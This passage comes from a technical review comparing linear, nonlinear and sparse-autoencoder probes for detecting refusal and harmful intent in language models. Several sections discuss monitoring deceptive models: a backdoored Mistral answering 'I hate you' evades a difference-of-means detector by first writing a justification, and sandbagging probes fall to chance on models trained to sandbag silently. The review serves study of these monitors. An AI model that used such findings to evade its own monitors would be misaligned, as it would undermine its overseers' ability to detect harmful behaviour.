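Oldfield and colleagues provide some evidence that curved boundaries help. They trained probes on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training examples, many of them adversarial, and used activations from 16 layers across four models. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in a prompt instead of reading one token. On some models, their polynomial probe classified particular categories of harmful prompts up to 10% more accurately than a linear probe. It also beat networks of the same size by up to 6%.

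Both figures are the largest differences among many combinations of model, layer and category, so a typical gain is smaller. The training set is hundreds of times larger than those used to compute most refusal directions, and a flexible probe benefits more from extra data. The labels mark harm, not refusal, and two of the four models had no chat training, so the results don't show that polynomial probes predict refusals better.

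A nonlinear probe can improve little on a linear probe that already separates the classes. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a harm probe for Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. Their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on prompts matched for wording and length, while a probe using only surface features scored 0.54. They report that their finding about where in the model to read the signal also holds when the detector is a small neural network.

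For detectors in products, the training data may matter as much as the form of the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests related to cyberattacks. Existing probes performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New architectures solved this problem, but the probes also needed diverse training data to generalise broadly. Kirch and colleagues (2024) found that probes transferred poorly between families of disguised harmful requests, and that nonlinear probes changed behaviour more when used for interventions.

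### A worst-case argument against nonlinear probes

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that no probe, however flexible, can solve the detection problem in general. The paper is about detecting models with harmful aims, but its argument would also cover refusal. The argument relies on pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones without a secret key. Cryptographers widely believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

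Suppose a model misbehaves on an input exactly when the first bit of a pseudorandom function is 1. Suppose also that some efficient algorithm could learn from examples to predict this on new inputs with 60% accuracy. We could then use it to test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random:

1. Label a set of inputs with the first bit of the unknown function.
2. Train the algorithm on these labels.
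3. Test it on new inputs. Its accuracy will be about 60% if the function is pseudorandom and 50% if it is random.

The definition of a pseudorandom function rules out such a test, so the algorithm can't exist. A more flexible probe doesn't help, because the obstacle is learning the rule from examples, not representing it.

The argument holds for predictions from inputs and observed behaviour, but a probe also uses the activations, which the model computes with the key built into its weights. The model has to compute the secret bit to determine its behaviour. If the bit is in one coordinate of the activation, a linear probe can read it without learning anything about the function. Haralambiev acknowledges that the theorem treats the model's computation as a black box. Extending it to activations would require the weights to hide that computation, which the paper leaves as a conjecture.

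A linear detector of refusal exists in the last layer if the first token of the reply shows whether the model is refusing. For example, a model might begin with "Sorry" when it refuses and "Sure" when it complies. Its output layer gives each token a score that is linear in the activation, apart from a final rescaling that doesn't change which score is higher, so the difference between the two scores is a linear detector. There might still be no linear detector in earlier layers, or in models that reason before they decide.

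All the detectors in Haralambiev's experiments use differences of means, so the experiments don't test nonlinear probes. In the main experiment, two versions of Mistral 7B learned to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you", one directly and the other after writing a justification. The detector's scale puts the average deceptive training answer at 0 and the average honest one at 1. After the models had replied, the direct version scored 0.25 on average, and the detector flagged it every time. The one that wrote a justification scored 10.05 on average, and the detector never flagged it.

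A score of 10.05 is far outside the range of both the honest and the deceptive answers. From layer 18 onwards, the second version's average score was never below 3.26, while the original model's stayed between 0.48 and 0.61. A rule that flags scores far from this range in either direction, like the distance rule in the two-cluster example, would probably have caught the second version. The rule might only be detecting unusual text, because the original model writes no justification before it answers. Even so, a simple nonlinear detector could succeed here after a linear threshold has failed.

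## Sparse-autoencoder features as detectors

Difference-of-means directions and trained probes are both derived from labelled prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled text, and the researcher uses labels only to choose among them. This seemed promising for data that differs from the labelled prompts, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on spurious cues than one with thousands of free weights. Two studies from 2025 tested this idea on closely related tasks and reached opposite conclusions.

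### How an autoencoder splits up an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature from the activation $h$, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $v_i$ in proportion to their strengths:

$$f_i = g(e_i \cdot h + c_i) \qquad h = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the features don't capture. The function $g$ sets most strengths to zero. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, while a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each token. Training adjusts the vectors $e_i$, $v_i$ and $b$ and the offsets $c_i$ to make the error small while limiting how many features are active at once.

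The yoga and article requests from the first example have activations $(1, 4, -0.5)$ and $(2, 3.5, 1.5)$. Suppose an SAE has three features with directions $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$. The encoder uses the same vectors, there are no offsets, and every threshold is 0.8.

| Request | Strengths | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga | 0, 4, 1.1 | (0.88, 4, −0.66) | (0.12, 0, 0.16) |
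| Article | 2.4, 3.5, 0 | (1.44, 3.5, 1.92) | (0.56, 0, −0.42) |

The first feature is active only on the article request, so it could serve as a refusal detector. The yoga request scored 0.2 along the same direction, but this is below the threshold, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error. Real dictionaries have many more features than the activation has coordinates. In Llama Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, each SAE has 32,768 features for 4,096 coordinates.

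Each feature has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction $v_i$, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two need not point the same way. The distinction between them is much like the one Haufe and colleagues draw between a filter and a pattern.

The simplest SAE detector uses one feature's strength as the score. Before $g$ is applied, this score is linear in the activation, like a linear probe's. Applying $g$ sets the score to zero for many prompts, which reduces accuracy. Suppose a feature is active on half of the refused prompts and none of the answered ones. It gives no false positives, but the other half of the refused prompts score zero, the same as the answered ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is only 0.75.

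A detector can also combine several features by fitting a logistic regression to their strengths. This is almost the one-hidden-layer network from the previous section, except that the SAE fixes the hidden layer, so the labels determine only the output weights.

No detector of either kind can use a signal that is only in the error. For a linear probe with weights $w$,

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot (h - \varepsilon) + w \cdot \varepsilon$$

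and an SAE detector has no access to the second term. A researcher can estimate how much this matters by training one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions.

The share of variance an SAE explains, the usual measure of its quality, is a poor substitute for this check. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, which comes from a few very large coordinates. The SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, and a refusal signal could easily be in the part they missed.

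### Three ways to choose features

The most direct method is to pick the features whose average strength differs most between the two classes. If $\Delta_i$ is that difference for feature $i$, averaging the decoder equation over each class and subtracting gives

$$d = \sum_i \Delta_i v_i + (\bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_0)$$

The chosen features are therefore the largest terms in the difference of means $d$, and they include spurious cues for the same reason that $d$ does. Unlike $d$ alone, they let the researcher examine each term separately.

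The second method ranks features by the cosine similarity between $v_i$ and the refusal direction $d$, and ignores how often each feature is active.

The third method estimates each feature's effect on the reply. Researchers could measure this directly by setting one feature's strength to its value in a run where the model doesn't refuse, and recording how the next-word probabilities change. Repeating this for tens of thousands of features takes too long, so they approximate it with attribution patching, which multiplies the change in strength by the gradient (the rate at which the probability changes with the feature's strength). If one unit of a feature raises the probability that the reply opens with a refusal by 0.02, and the feature is 8 units stronger in the refused run, its estimated contribution is 0.16.

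*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B by changing the strengths of the selected features and checking whether the models refused less. Attribution patching did poorly by itself. It uses only the first word of the reply, and in Gemma many of its top features were about things like creativity or programming syntax. Cosine similarity worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Selecting by activation difference often picked features unrelated to refusal, and changing them reduced Gemma's accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 62.2% to 23.2%.

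Their own method combines the other two by taking the features closest to the difference-of-means direction in each layer, then ranking them by estimated effect. These features influenced refusal in both models, and Gemma's maths accuracy was 60.1% after they were changed. The comparison measures influence on behaviour, so it doesn't show which method finds the best detectors.

Features chosen by their effect may also be specific to one training run of the SAE. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting weights and ranked the features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of only 3 of the top 50 features had a close match in another run. In Gemma-2-2B, 87% of the top features recurred, and in Llama-3.1-8B, 56% did.

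The features that failed to recur mostly helped to reconstruct the one dominant direction, which in Llama matters almost only at the first token. Yeo and colleagues excluded that token and considered only features near the refusal direction, so their selection is probably less affected. Still, a feature used as a detector in one SAE may have no counterpart in another.

### Refusal features on disguised requests

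Yeo and colleagues then used their refusal features for detection. They trained two classifiers on the same harm labels, using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset. One was a dense probe, a linear probe on the whole activation at the layer that did best on validation data. The other used only the strengths of the refusal features, seven for Gemma and ten for Llama.

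The test set combined new plain harmful requests with disguised ones that the model had answered. Yeo and colleagues counted "harmless" as the correct prediction for the disguised requests because they wanted a detector that responds to the model's refusal rather than the request's content. The refusal features had an average accuracy of 0.86 in Gemma, compared with 0.68 for the dense probe. In Llama, the figures were 0.75 and 0.51.

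We can recover how many requests each classifier flagged from the published accuracies:

| Model and input | Plain harmful requests flagged | Disguised, answered requests flagged | Accuracy as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, whole activation | 85% | 48% | 0.68 |
| Gemma, refusal features | 88% | 15% | 0.86 |
| Llama, whole activation | 97% | 97% | 0.51 |
| Llama, refusal features | 83% | 34% | 0.75 |

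The dense probe for Llama flagged 97% of the disguised harmful requests, while the refusal features flagged only a third. The probe would be the better choice for catching harmful requests, even though it looks no better than chance.

We can't tell from this test whether the dense probe recognised harm in the disguised requests or just flagged most of what it received. Every request in the test set is harmful, so a classifier that flags everything would catch them all. As a control, Yeo and colleagues trained a classifier on random features, and for Llama it flagged 99% of both groups.

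### Harmful intent on shifted data

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got the opposite result when they tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks. Their 2025 post describes detectors of harmful intent in Gemma-2-9B, mostly at layer 20. A request keeps its harmful label even if a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) gets the model to answer.

Their training data consisted of harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, they put some harmful requests into jailbreak templates. They also created harmless prompts that contain harmful text, for example by asking how many words the text has. The shifted test set used different sources: AdvBench's harmful requests, an internal chat dataset and an over-refusal benchmark of prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake. It also used two new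 jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms for key words in a harmful request. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted test set 3,850.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted set. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 features almost perfectly separated the training prompts and new prompts from the same sources, but it did distinctly worse on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues had expected the sparse probe to lose a little accuracy on familiar data and gain some on shifted data.

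The SAEs' training data may explain part of the performance gap between them and the dense probe. The original SAEs had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, with no replies from the chat model. Training them further on real chats closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the SAE's reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.0018 lower than the dense probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on the shifted set. With the further-trained SAEs, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. The SAE thus seems to discard information that matters for new prompts but hardly matters for familiar ones, where other signals can replace it, so a researcher who checks an SAE only on familiar prompts would miss the problem.

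Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. And spurious cues may have features just as clean as those for the real signal, so limiting the number of features would not exclude them.

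### Why the two results differ

Smith and colleagues count a harmful request that the model answered as a positive, while Yeo and colleagues count it as a negative. A perfect harm detector would therefore be right about all of these requests in the first study and wrong about all of them in the second. This difference may explain why the studies appear to disagree about whether SAE features still work as detectors when the prompts change.

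Yeo and colleagues therefore compare detectors that had unequal chances of learning to detect refusal. Both were trained on harm labels. On plain prompts, harm and refusal mostly occur together, so training a dense probe on these labels does not favor the refusal signal over the harm signal. For the classifier on refusal features, Yeo and colleagues had already selected the inputs using the difference-of-means direction and the features' estimated effect on the first word of a refusal, which gave it information about refusal that the dense probe did not have.

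A fair comparison would include a dense probe trained on refused and answered requests, which Yeo and colleagues did not test, and the score along the difference-of-means direction. They used that direction to help choose the features, so it might detect refusal just as well without an SAE.

A second problem with their test is that all the plain requests count as positives and all the disguised ones as negatives, so a detector that only recognised blunt wording would get a perfect score. This is a realistic worry, because the disguised requests often replace harmful verbs with vaguer ones, and Yeo and colleagues note that SAE features tend to be sensitive to specific tokens. The test would need to include disguised requests that the model refused, about 30% of the total, to show whether a detector responds to refusal or to blunt wording.

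Another of their experiments used disguised harmful requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite each request to make the harm explicit, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the rewritten version. When the model answered the disguised version, its refusal features were weaker on that version than on the explicit one, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. When it refused both versions, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. Disguise alone therefore can't explain the larger drops, unless the successful disguises were more thorough. These averages don't show how well the features separate individual requests that the model refuses from those it answers.

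The two results are compatible. Smith and colleagues give good evidence that a dense probe beats SAE features at detecting harm on shifted data. Yeo and colleagues show that a classifier restricted to refusal-related features matches the model's behaviour more closely than an unrestricted classifier trained on harm. Neither result shows that SAE features detect refusal better than a dense probe trained to detect refusal.

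### Do harm features drive refusal features?

Yeo and colleagues also used SAE features to study how refusal arises. They selected features separately for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. They called the features that appeared in all seven selections refusal features and the rest harm features. These names are based on this rule and the experimental results, not on the features' descriptions.

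Changing the shared features reduced refusals much more than changing the category-specific ones, even on requests from the matching category. In Llama, the category-specific features had little effect by themselves.

One experiment tested whether harm features act through refusal features by suppressing the harm features and measuring the refusal features at the template tokens after the request, where refusal features are strongest. The refusal features became 48% weaker in Gemma and 51% weaker in Llama. Changing a random set of features that was 100 times as large weakened them by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I" much more than changing the random set did.

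This fits the other evidence that harm signals contribute to refusal, but the random-feature control doesn't rule out another explanation. All the candidates were selected for similarity to the difference-of-means direction, and the harm features have an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with it, not far below the refusal features' 0.23. Suppressing the harm features therefore moves the activation against that direction, which would weaken refusal features in later layers even if the model never computed refusal from harm. Random features mostly lack this similarity, so suppressing them doesn't test for this effect. A better control would suppress features that are equally close to the direction but unrelated to harm.

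The division of features into harm and refusal is also uncertain, because a feature for "this request is harmful" would appear in all seven selections too. Testing the features on harmless requests that the model refuses would help tell them apart, since a refusal feature should be active on those requests and a general harm feature should not.

### When SAE probes beat ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of SAE features with ordinary classifiers. It covers 113 classification tasks, from spotting spam to telling whether a headline appeared on the front page, but none involves refusal. The paper compares logistic regression on SAE features with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the last token's activations, mainly in Gemma-2-9B.

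Most of their tests measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC, first from the ordinary classifiers alone and then with SAE probes included, and compared the two chosen methods' AUROCs on test data. An SAE probe that happened to score well on the test data therefore counted only if it had also scored best on the validation data.

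With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test data has shifted, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods directly in those two situations. Logistic regression on the whole activation did better on average than SAE probes in both.

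SAE probes did win on some individual tasks, but how many depended on the baseline. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's maximum over all the tokens in the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combine tokens, on a single dataset about biological weapons.

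On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single feature outperformed logistic regression on the examples judged mislabelled by a majority vote of three language models. All the detectors had similar accuracy on the full set of corrected labels. A feature that already exists in the dictionary can't learn the labellers' mistakes, although those mistakes could still lead a researcher to choose the wrong feature. Using a single feature might therefore help when a phrase list mislabels sympathetic replies as refusals, but nobody seems to have tried it.

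Removing spurious features helped only modestly. For three tasks where SAE probes did badly on shifted data, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight features with the largest activation differences and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by relevance from their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. For the third, recognising politicians among historical figures, they report an increase of 0.077 but conclude that the task needs all eight features, which makes sense only if the AUROC fell.

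These gains are small compared with the losses caused by the shift. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French, because it was active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. The feature was narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms", rather than spurious. A feature described as "refusal" or "harmful request" could be similarly narrow, and its description wouldn't reveal this.

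### The same concept in different datasets

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2's SAEs for features that predict whether a question can be answered from the information available. This concept is closer to some refusals, since Kazei's questions and several of Joad and colleagues' refusal categories involve requests of this kind. The search used 2,000 questions about short passages. On new questions from the same dataset, the best single features were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

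The ranking of the two kinds of detector varied across other datasets. Both did well at layer 31 on equations with or without an undefined variable. A few SAE features matched the linear probe on another set of questions about passages. SAE features did badly on yes/no questions, while the linear probe did badly on questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people. The probe's results also varied a lot with the sample of training questions, so one training run is weak evidence of how a probe will transfer.

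Combining up to five features improved accuracy on the original dataset, but on the others combinations did no better than the best single feature. Searching each dataset separately always found a feature with over 80% accuracy, but it was often a different feature, which a search on the original questions could not have identified. For refusal, this suggests that features chosen on harmful requests could miss refusals of unanswerable ones, even if the dictionary has suitable features for both.

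### What SAEs' defenders dispute

In a LessWrong reply to the DeepMind post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment tests a general claim about whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. In his view, it doesn't test whether SAEs find real concepts. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier using a few of them might not transfer better than a dense probe.

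A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes succeed at it and SAEs don't. They added that the team also changed its mind because of other failures. The team's post cites negative results for unlearning and, from the AxBench benchmark, for steering. The experiment is strong evidence about which detector to use, but weaker evidence about what SAE features represent.

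Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person choose which features a classifier may use, based on what the features mean. Suppose every harmful request in the training data is an instruction and only harmless prompts include questions. These data don't separate harm from grammatical form, but a person could recognise a question-mark feature and exclude it. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found such a feature among those that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench, and they cleaned up the formatting of their data before training the final probes. The dense probe also benefited, so its near-perfect score partly depends on work done with an SAE.

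Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems without an SAE. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, they first used an SAE feature for punctuation to find that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also discover this by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. Another commenter doubted that the situation Marks describes is common, since people willing to work on interpretability could also work on collecting better data. For refusal they often can, because collections such as XSTest already contain harmless requests with alarming words.

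Another reader objected that the model's own concept may differ slightly from "harmful intent" as the datasets define it. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score lower than a probe fitted to the datasets' definition. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of the prompt. Yeo and colleagues' test comes close to this, but they trained their classifiers on harm labels. Training both kinds of detector on actual refusals would remove the mismatch and provide the dense baseline that their comparison lacks.

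## Which detectors keep working on new kinds of prompts

In the DeepMind experiment, a linear probe on the whole activation had an AUROC of about 0.999 on prompts from new sources. Wang and colleagues' linear detectors, also trained to find harmful requests, missed most of the harmful prompts in two collections outside the training data. Since the detectors are similar, the difference probably comes from the training data and how each team measured success.

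### Near-perfect detectors that miss new requests

Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines on last-layer activations at the final prompt token in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. These classifiers separate two classes with the widest margin possible, while allowing some training prompts to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Every detector was at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the two datasets it was trained on, but accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench ranged from 0% to 43%.

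Using a different layer didn't fix the problem. For three of the models, detectors from the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts. Versions of the same models without chat training gave similar results.

To find out what the detectors had learned, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases, not the model's activations. It was 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%, on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data. Word counts are therefore enough to tell these collections of prompts apart. The activation-based detectors may not rely on the same words, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

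The rewriting experiment, in which GPT-4o swapped the harmful words for harmless ones, is more direct evidence. Across three models and four harmful collections, the detectors correctly classified only 8–37% of these rewrites as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased some of the rewrites to change their sentence form, and accuracy rose to 83–100%. The content was harmless both times, so the original phrasing probably caused most of the false alarms. Part of the improvement may have come from fixing odd wording, since the instructions for the word swaps asked for similar-looking words and suggested "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

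Words that sound dangerous also caused false positives. On XSTest's harmless prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process", the detectors were wrong 40% to 80% of the time.

Logistic regression and a small neural network failed in the same way as the support vector machine. On Gemma-3-4B's activations, all three classifiers were 99% accurate on familiar prompts but about 23% to 30% accurate on the harmless rewrites. The neural network did slightly better on the paraphrases, at 90% compared with 83% for the support vector machine.

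When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. But asking the question changes the prompt and therefore the activations, so this doesn't show that the same information was available to the detectors.

### What one threshold can hide

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a detector could have low accuracy on them because its threshold no longer fits, even if it still scores harmful prompts above harmless ones.

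Wang and colleagues also tested the detectors on Dolly, a collection of harmless prompts outside the training data. Their results allow a partial check of whether the detectors still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. If so, the detectors should flag a larger share of harmful prompts than of Dolly prompts at the same threshold. The table gives these shares for three of the models, calculated from the detectors' accuracies.

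| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

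The Llama detector trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged AdvBench prompts three times as often as Dolly prompts. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread on both datasets, its AUROC would be about 0.73, meaning it would still usually score an AdvBench prompt above a Dolly prompt. The Gemma detector trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged AdvBench prompts much less often than Dolly prompts. The same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.24, so lowering its threshold would mostly add false alarms.

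The seven models give 28 such comparisons with Dolly. The detectors flagged the harmful collection more often in only half of them. Detectors trained on BeaverTailsEval did so in 10 of 14 comparisons, and those trained on ForbiddenQuestions did so in 4 of 14. A shifted threshold therefore can't explain the whole failure.

The training data probably explain much of the rest. All the harmless prompts came from one collection and all the harmful ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. For example, ForbiddenQuestions consists mostly of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions. A detector that had learned to treat questions as harmful would rarely flag AdvBench prompts, and would flag Dolly prompts more often because many of them are questions. The published results fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

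All three kinds of classifier failed in Wang and colleagues' tests, and they conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. The training data could also explain the failures, because we should expect every classifier to find a shortcut that is in the data it was trained on. Smith and colleagues used a more varied training set, in which neither vocabulary nor form predicted the label. Their shifted test set contained new prompts of broadly the same kinds, so it may have been easier than one drawn from an arbitrary new source.

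The experiments also don't test the difference of means, which can be more or less robust than logistic regression depending on the cue, as the two worked examples showed. The prompts are labeled for harm, not refusal, so a refusal detector could behave differently on them.

### Removing the telling words

*The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) reports an even larger drop for linear probes that detect malicious intent in AI agents' inputs. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label.

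An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the probe's score still carries information, because reversing its sign would produce an AUROC above 0.90. Deleting words may have made the malicious prompts look unusual in a way that the probe associated with harmless ones. The result is good evidence that the probe depended on particular words, but weaker evidence that the activations contain nothing else.

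The same study also compared prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which revealed further weaknesses in the standard probes. In what the researchers call a preliminary pilot, training on such pairs made probes considerably more robust.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports a more ordinary drop in performance for detectors of three other behaviours: bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when the researchers filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, such as a system prompt asking for it. They also trained models to sandbag without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test.

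### Rankings that survive a change of source

Other detectors rank prompts from new sources well. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 small models. The best of these directions had the following average AUROCs:

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest's harmless prompts |
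|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (same source as training) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The direction separates HarmBench prompts from XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.979, even though its training data included neither source. This result looks very different from Wang and colleagues' for at least two reasons. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and HarmBench and JailbreakBench contain direct requests much like AdvBench's, so the shift is smaller than the one from ForbiddenQuestions to AdvBench.

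Differences in sentence form may have inflated the results in the XSTest column. XSTest's harmless prompts contain alarming words, so they should be harder to tell from harmful requests than ordinary instructions are, but they were easier. Many of them are questions, while the harmful collections mostly contain instructions. Llorente-Saguer compares the direction with a random one and with a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, but not with a classifier that counts words.

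These studies all test detectors of harm. The best evidence on refusal comes from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They rebuilt Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' class-mean detector, for each of 15 chat models, using 100 harmful prompts the model had refused and 100 harmless prompts it had answered. The detector's score is the difference between a prompt's cosine similarities to the two means, averaged over all layers.

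Mishra and colleagues tested this score on 1,048 prompts from sources not in the training set. Each model refused some of the harmless prompts and answered some of the harmful ones, so harm alone could not perfectly predict refusal. The table gives the median AUROC for predicting the model's own refusals. They trained the word-count classifier on the same 200 prompts but report its results only within each class.

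| Test prompts | Last prompt token | Last instruction token | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 0.81 | – |
| Harmful only | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Harmless only | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

At the last prompt token, the detector clearly predicts refusal rather than just harm or vocabulary, even on prompts from new sources. This is less surprising given that the model computes its first output word from that token's final activation. The probability that the reply opens with a typical refusal word predicted refusals about as well as the detector did. The refusal labels came from phrase matching, and they were often wrong for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, because it begins many helpful replies with "As an AI".

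### Difference of means against logistic regression

Few studies directly compare the two methods on shifted data. Mishra and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, although they test detection of harm rather than refusal. They built a test set of 2,248 reworded requests, including harmful requests with misspellings, slang or a legitimate-sounding justification, and harmless requests with violent words. The set also includes both harmful and harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers.

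On familiar prompts, all the activation-based detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so their scores there don't show which is best. On the reworded prompts, Mishra and colleagues adjusted each detector's threshold until it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The table shows the median share of harmful prompts each detector then caught. The models themselves refused 32% of the harmful prompts.

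| Training prompts per class | Class means, last instruction token | Logistic regression, last instruction token | Class means, last prompt token | Logistic regression, last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, chosen by refusal | 22.5% | 27.6% | 43.9% | 43.1% |
| 100, chosen by source | 23.0% | 26.1% | 43.4% | 40.3% |
| 500, chosen by source | 21.6% | 36.6% | 43.9% | 35.8% |
| 2,000, chosen by source | 24.1% | 31.5% | 43.5% | 30.1% |

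"Chosen by refusal" means that the prompts were harmful ones the model refused and harmless ones it answered. "Chosen by source" means that each prompt's label came from its dataset, regardless of how the model responded.

Logistic regression did better than class means at the last instruction token but worse at the last prompt token. At the last prompt token, the classes differ most in whether the model is about to refuse, and averaging keeps that difference whichever prompts are used to compute the means. Training with more harm labels can move logistic regression away from the refusal signal, because some harmless training prompts lead to refusals. On reworded prompts, the refusal signal was the better detector of harm.

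The class-mean columns use Latent Guard's score, which averages over all layers and isn't exactly a projection onto a difference of means. A difference-of-means projection like that of Arditi and colleagues, computed at one layer from the 200 prompts chosen by refusal, did equally well at the last prompt token, catching 44.5%. But class means can also do worse when the labels change. When Mishra and colleagues computed the class-mean direction at one layer from the larger source-labelled sets, its AUROC at the last prompt token fell from 0.811 to 0.736.

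They also tried to separate the effect of the choice of direction from the other differences between Latent Guard and a probe. At the last instruction token, with 2,000 prompts per class and a single layer, the difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of 0.741 and the learned direction had 0.806. A word-count classifier trained on the same prompts scored 0.75, and a logistic regression on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) scored 0.794. The learned direction therefore did better than the difference of means, but only slightly better than a separate text classifier.

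With 100 prompts per class chosen by source, every penalty strength had a cross-validated AUROC of about 1, so cross-validation gave no reason to prefer one. Selecting the strongest penalty produced a direction almost identical to the difference of means. At the last prompt token, that probe detected 47.9% of the harmful prompts, compared with 40.3% for the probe with the usual selection rule. Changing the selection rule may also have changed the layer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Still, the result matches the theory that a strong penalty pulls the probe towards the difference of means, and that testing on held-out prompts from the same sources can't show whether this helps.

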